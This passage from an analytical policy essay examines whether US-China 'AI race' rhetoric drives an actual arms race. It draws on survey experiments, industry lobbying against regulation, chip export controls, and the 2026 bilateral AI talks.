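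The only clear effect Zhang and Dafoe found was that the war-risk message reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. That figure appears to describe the fall in the average answer on a scale from −2 to 2, which was roughly 0.61 in the control group and 0.45 after the message, according to the published tables. The share of people who agreed fell by only three percentage points. Much of the change came from a rise in the share who disagreed, from 14% to 20%.

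Thompson and Bremmer could take some comfort from this result, since a warning about the dangers of an arms race slightly reduced support for one. But the common-humanity message contained the same warning, word for word, and did not have this effect. Either the quotation from Musk made the difference or the result is partly due to chance.

Zhang and Dafoe's experiment cannot settle whether talk of an arms race causes one, because it compared different arguments about a race, and even the control group had just read that one was beginning. It also tested members of the American public after a single short text, whereas the argument that such talk is self-fulfilling is mainly about officials in two governments who hear it for years.

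Beliefs about what a rival is doing seem to have a larger effect. In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults about AI-enabled weapons, and 39% supported developing them. Support rose to 53% if another country was developing them, and strong support roughly doubled to 25%, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Axios does not say that the two questions went to separate random groups, so some of the rise may come from asking one after the other. The second question also presented the rival's programme as a fact, so the poll supports the argument's claim that people respond to a rival's build-up but does not show whether a slogan could convince them that one was under way.

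Many Americans overestimate China's position in AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that Americans who considered China more advanced outnumbered those who chose the United States by three to one, though many were unsure. The best American models were ahead at the time. Race talk may have contributed to this mistake, but so may news of impressive Chinese models. The tendency also appeared in Zhang and Dafoe's earlier survey, in which 53% of those asked about China rated its AI research as above average or the best in the world, while 46% of those asked about the United States gave it that rating.

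### Deeds, words and real threats

Defenders of race language can reply that governments pay more attention to what their rivals build and forbid than to what they say. The order of events gives this some support, since China published its plan to lead the world in AI fifteen months before the Wired essay appeared. The American threat to ZTE's chip supply in 2018 was enough to show officials in Beijing the danger of depending on American technology. A chip ban is also more convincing than a speech because the country that imposes it loses some sales.

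Officials' public language may not reflect what they believe. *The three main doctrines* quotes journalists who say that President Biden's senior officials, in background conversations, described a policy designed to keep China from getting ahead in AI, whatever they said in public. If those officials believed in the race anyway, milder speeches would have changed little.

However, the reply separates words from deeds too sharply. A government that wants to ban exports has to justify the ban at home, and it can readily do so by citing a race with a dangerous rival. He and Heeks's idea of securitisation describes this step. Even if Beijing ignored race talk, the talk could help to cause a race by making it easier for Washington to adopt restrictions that Beijing could not ignore. This seems the most plausible way for talk to lead to a race, though it would be hard to prove, because the same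 fear of China could produce both the talk and the ban.

A second reply is that real threats need to be named. In the first version of the game, if the true chance that the rival will hold back is 0.3, holding back is worth 1.2 and racing 2.3. A government that avoided alarming language and went on believing the chance was 0.8 would wrongly hold back. Few of the critics would deny this. The Bulletin's article calls China and Russia real threats and warns against complacency, and Rendall and colleagues count being overtaken among the dangers of a race. The critics object to claims that go beyond the evidence, so this reply defends only people who can show that China is doing what they say.

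Sarah Kreps defends acceleration itself in Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). She argues that much of the danger lies in the long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when governments may misjudge one another, and that faster development could make relations more stable by shortening that period. But the ambiguity would last until AGI arrives, and until then each acceleration gives the rival another reason to expect no restraint.

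If actions matter more than words, reassurance also requires action. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues propose doing the same with research on how to keep advanced AI under control. No state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so the United States could share this research with little disadvantage to itself, and China would have some evidence of restraint without having to rely on American statements.

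## How race language has been used and what became of cooperation

Companies can also use race language to seek looser rules, defence contracts or subsidies, by arguing that these are needed to beat China. Some critics think much of the race talk began as this kind of lobbying.

*When the Chips Are Down*, a paper dated April 2026 by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traced such uses of race language. One of the four, a journalist, drew on it for *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published the next month in Transformer, an AI policy publication that another of the four edits. Transformer's main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving, appears in the story. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it gave OpenAI $30 million and funded two research organisations that influenced the American chip controls. The article discloses these ties. A foundation concerned with global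 catastrophic risk might welcome criticism of companies that fight safety rules more than criticism of the chip controls, but the article criticises both.

### Race language against regulation

In April 2018, six months before the Wired essay, Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to the US Senate about Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Zuckerberg, who had jogged around Tiananmen Square two years earlier in a publicity stunt to court Beijing, warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as face recognition, its companies would "fall behind Chinese competitors". He was still making this argument in August 2026, when he called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as Rendall and colleagues quote him.

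Even earlier, in 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. One official decided it was a sales pitch. The essay therefore did not give companies the idea of using China this way, though it may have given them a better phrase for it.

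In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Eric Schmidt chaired and on which industry was well represented, used the same fear to ask the government to do more. It called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking machines. Palantir and Scale AI, which both pressed for more military spending on AI to counter China, won large Pentagon contracts in this period, including a $249 million deal for Scale in 2022. The order of events fits the critics' account, but the Pentagon had other reasons to buy software and might have signed the contracts anyway.

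The campaign against California's SB 1047 is a clearer case of the argument being used against safety rules. The 2024 bill would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Responsible Statecraft points out that opponents also made economic arguments about innovation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his stated reason was that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them for risky purposes. The China argument may have helped, but the veto alone does not show how much.

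By then the argument had spread well beyond safety. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, describes how industry and national security figures used the argument against antitrust and privacy rules, and how it grew from an occasional talking point into an established position. When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its reply and cited it as a reason to relax copyright limits on training data.

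The plan, published in July 2025, opened by describing the United States as being in "a race to achieve global dominance". It called for removing regulatory barriers, building data centres faster, discouraging state regulation and buying more AI for the government. Much of this matched what OpenAI and others had requested. But the companies may not have needed to do much to persuade the administration, because several of Trump's AI appointees had come from the same circle of investors and technology firms.

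Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," but this has not always worked in Congress. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI warned that the country would lose the race without it. The House passed the ban in May 2025, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

Race language came from politicians as well as lobbyists. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often invoked rivalry between countries. One chief executive cautioned senators against adopting rules like China's. But Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, raised China himself. He observed that Beijing wanted its AI to reinforce Communist Party values, and he worried about how to promote AI that would strengthen open societies. His concern is close to Thompson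 and Bremmer's, and it is as much a reason to regulate American AI as to leave it alone.

### Opposite policies from one premise

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Transformer article links this policy partly to a belief that AGI was coming and that the first country to build it would gain irreversible dominance. The belief spread in the White House after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Chips looked like the best way to apply pressure because China could not easily make its own.

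The Trump administration continued to describe AI as a race but changed the policy. On his first day in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. DeepSeek released R1 the same day, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the model showed that the race was close and that Trump had been right to lift rules that held back American companies. Sacks also had a different idea of victory, in which "the world runs on the American technology stack". In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue.

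The wish to beat China can justify either allowing or blocking chip sales to Chinese companies, because the word "race" doesn't specify the goal. If the goal is to reach AGI first, selling a chip to a Chinese company helps a rival, but if the goal is market share, the same sale keeps a customer who might otherwise buy from Huawei.

Companies have described the race in ways that suit their business. Nvidia, which sells chips, argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Anthropic, which buys chips and competes with Chinese models, has called for tighter controls, and its *2028* (2026) argued that the United States and its allies had limited time to secure their lead over authoritarian governments. A political motive can also hide a commercial one. Phenomenal World (2025) traced the turn towards exports to American technology companies that had reached the limits of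 what they could earn under hardware controls. The match between each company's business and its account of the race is better evidence for the critics than any single lobbying campaign, but it does not prove bad faith, since people who sell chips may honestly think chips decide the outcome.

The policy of selling chips to keep China dependent works only if China wants to buy them. But by November 2026 Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, according to Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

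### Whether deregulation would win a race

Most critics attack the idea of a race, but Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts it for the sake of argument. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), he asks whether a country that wants to win should drop its safety rules, a policy he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He thinks the sacrifice makes sense only if the extra speed produces a lasting lead, if rules slow companies down, and if the lead adds more to national security than dropping the rules takes away.

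Like Arbel and Tokson, Abiri rejects the first assumption because AI spreads quickly. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. A country that skips three months of testing gains little if its rival catches up within eight months. But someone who expects AI to start improving itself very soon would still want to gain those three months.

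His evidence on the second assumption is thinner. He acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental law, and one review he cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. He credits such rules with helping to create the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. But carmakers had years to adapt to emissions standards, while AI companies release new models every few months, so a two-month review would matter more to AI companies.

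The third assumption concerns dangers at home. Abiri thinks that without rules, cyberattacks and disinformation would spread in the near term, more people would become able to make biological weapons, and companies would eventually deploy AGI that nobody could control. Leading China would not protect Americans from an accident or from a criminal using an American model. This is his best argument because it holds even if regulation is costly and leads last for years. But it supports only rules that reduce such dangers, so a company could accept it fully and still want looser copyright law.

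### Interest and sincerity

A speaker who profits from a claim may still be right. Zuckerberg had an obvious interest in weak rules on face recognition, but in the year he testified, Chinese teams dominated the face recognition contest that Allison and Schmidt later cited. Besides pointing out a speaker's interest, the critics have to show that the claim is false or exaggerated.

There is some evidence against the claim that China is racing to AGI. The AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of China's AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It concentrates on spreading AI through industry, above all to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic change. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also has not brought the country's computing power under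 central control, which a state project to build AGI on the American model would require. That much computing power would be hard to centralise in secret.

Many advocates seem sincere, as the article grants. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is the hardest to explain for anyone who sees race language as a cover for deregulation. In a 2024 essay he proposed an "entente" in which allied democracies would build powerful AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. Authoritarian states could then either become democratic and share the benefits or face a stronger military. But in July 2023 he had also asked the Senate for a testing and auditing system for new models, which would bind his own company.

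Amodei's position is partly self-interested, since chip controls hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. It still carries more weight than the position of a company that would lose little from any policy it uses the race to justify. His example also shows that race language does not have to lead to deregulation. But a sincere belief that China is racing can still be wrong. The Biden officials who feared a Chinese lead in AGI appear to have been sincere, and they acted on the version of the race with the weakest evidence.

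### From shared standards to rival institutions

Thompson and Bremmer had wanted the United States and China to write rules for AI together, and Bremmer continued to argue for cooperation. In 2023 he and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argued in Foreign Affairs that technology companies had become powers in their own right and needed to take part in governing AI alongside governments. To prevent an all-out AI arms race, they suggested borrowing the monitoring and verification methods that had worked in Cold War arms control. Bremmer also served on a United Nations advisory body, which in 2024 recommended an international scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue.

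American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first government talks devoted to AI but issued no joint statement. That November, at a meeting in Peru, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement did not address privacy, surveillance or ethical standards, the subjects of the essay.

DeepSeek's R1 then made each side less inclined to wait for the other. Americans who had relied on chip controls to keep China well behind saw China produce a comparable model after four months. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how the controls raised Chinese developers' costs but also pushed them towards models that needed less computing power. Americans could take this as a reason to tighten the controls or to abandon them, but it gave them little reason to share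 standards with China.

In July 2025 China answered the American AI Action Plan within days with its own plan, which called for international cooperation and multilateral standards. The Loop's *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race* calls that approach "cooperative but state-directed". China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. Samm Sacks was at a conference in the city when the American plan appeared, and a Chinese participant remarked there that the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, reported second-hand, but it is rare testimony that American race talk weakened the case for restraint inside China.

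In December 2025, the month of the H200 decision, the United States launched Pax Silica, a group of friendly countries that want to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips. China and the United States now each had its own AI institution. These bodies could help build the rival technological spheres the essay had warned of, though a government can buy American chips and still attend meetings in Shanghai.

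### The talks of 2026

In May 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading for the United States. Shortly before, he had written that the threat to AI safety lay in "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard", which made him an unlikely advocate for joint standards. In early June the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI.

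The talks went ahead in September as part of trade negotiations. Bessent said officials had picked up where they "left off in Beijing" (Mueller, *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the talks the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, the two sides agreed to hold regular exchanges on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for warning each other about incidents.

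The United States and China did not agree on a name for their AI dialogue. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term AI, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese government's version of the announcement, quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" but is otherwise almost word for word the same. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gave November as the date of the next round. By early December, public reports had not made clear whether that round had taken place.

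Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins was in the news less than two weeks before this agreement. Race language evidently does not rule out cooperation, at least between leaders who want a deal for other reasons. But the deal commits them to very little. Bessent told an audience in New York in November that the two sides would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and communicate about serious incidents. He did not commit to slowing development (ChinaTechNews, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). The governments have not said who will staff the incident channel or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

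A few days after that speech, on the day Trump left for Asia to see Xi, the administration issued a rule to restrict the renting of American chips abroad. Data centres that serve Chinese customers must identify their end users, and chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licences, as Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. Bessent's department helped write the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The department was therefore helping to cut off China's computing power while negotiating with China on AI safety.

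Xi met Trump anyway, in Shenzhen on 19 November. He called for the two countries to coordinate on the security risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. If China describes the agreement in the same way, it goes well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at others of "major" actions or operations. The narrower wording might allow a drone to pick its own target in a small skirmish, which the broader wording would rule out.

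The dispute over chips remained unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump also opposed global rules on AI at the Shenzhen summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The technology analyst Paul Triolo had predicted in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that America's aggressive approach to China would wreck progress towards a global framework for AI safety. He was largely right about the framework, but the two rivals began to talk about safety while the controls were getting tighter.

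The measures the two governments have discussed look more like the crisis hotlines of the first Cold War than the cooperation Thompson and Bremmer had in mind. Thompson and Bremmer hoped that working together on standards would keep the American and Chinese technology sectors from separating. In 2026 the governments cooperated on accidents and weapons while continuing to separate the sectors. Bessent told CNBC that the United States wanted to "de-risk" its relationship with China without decoupling from it, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
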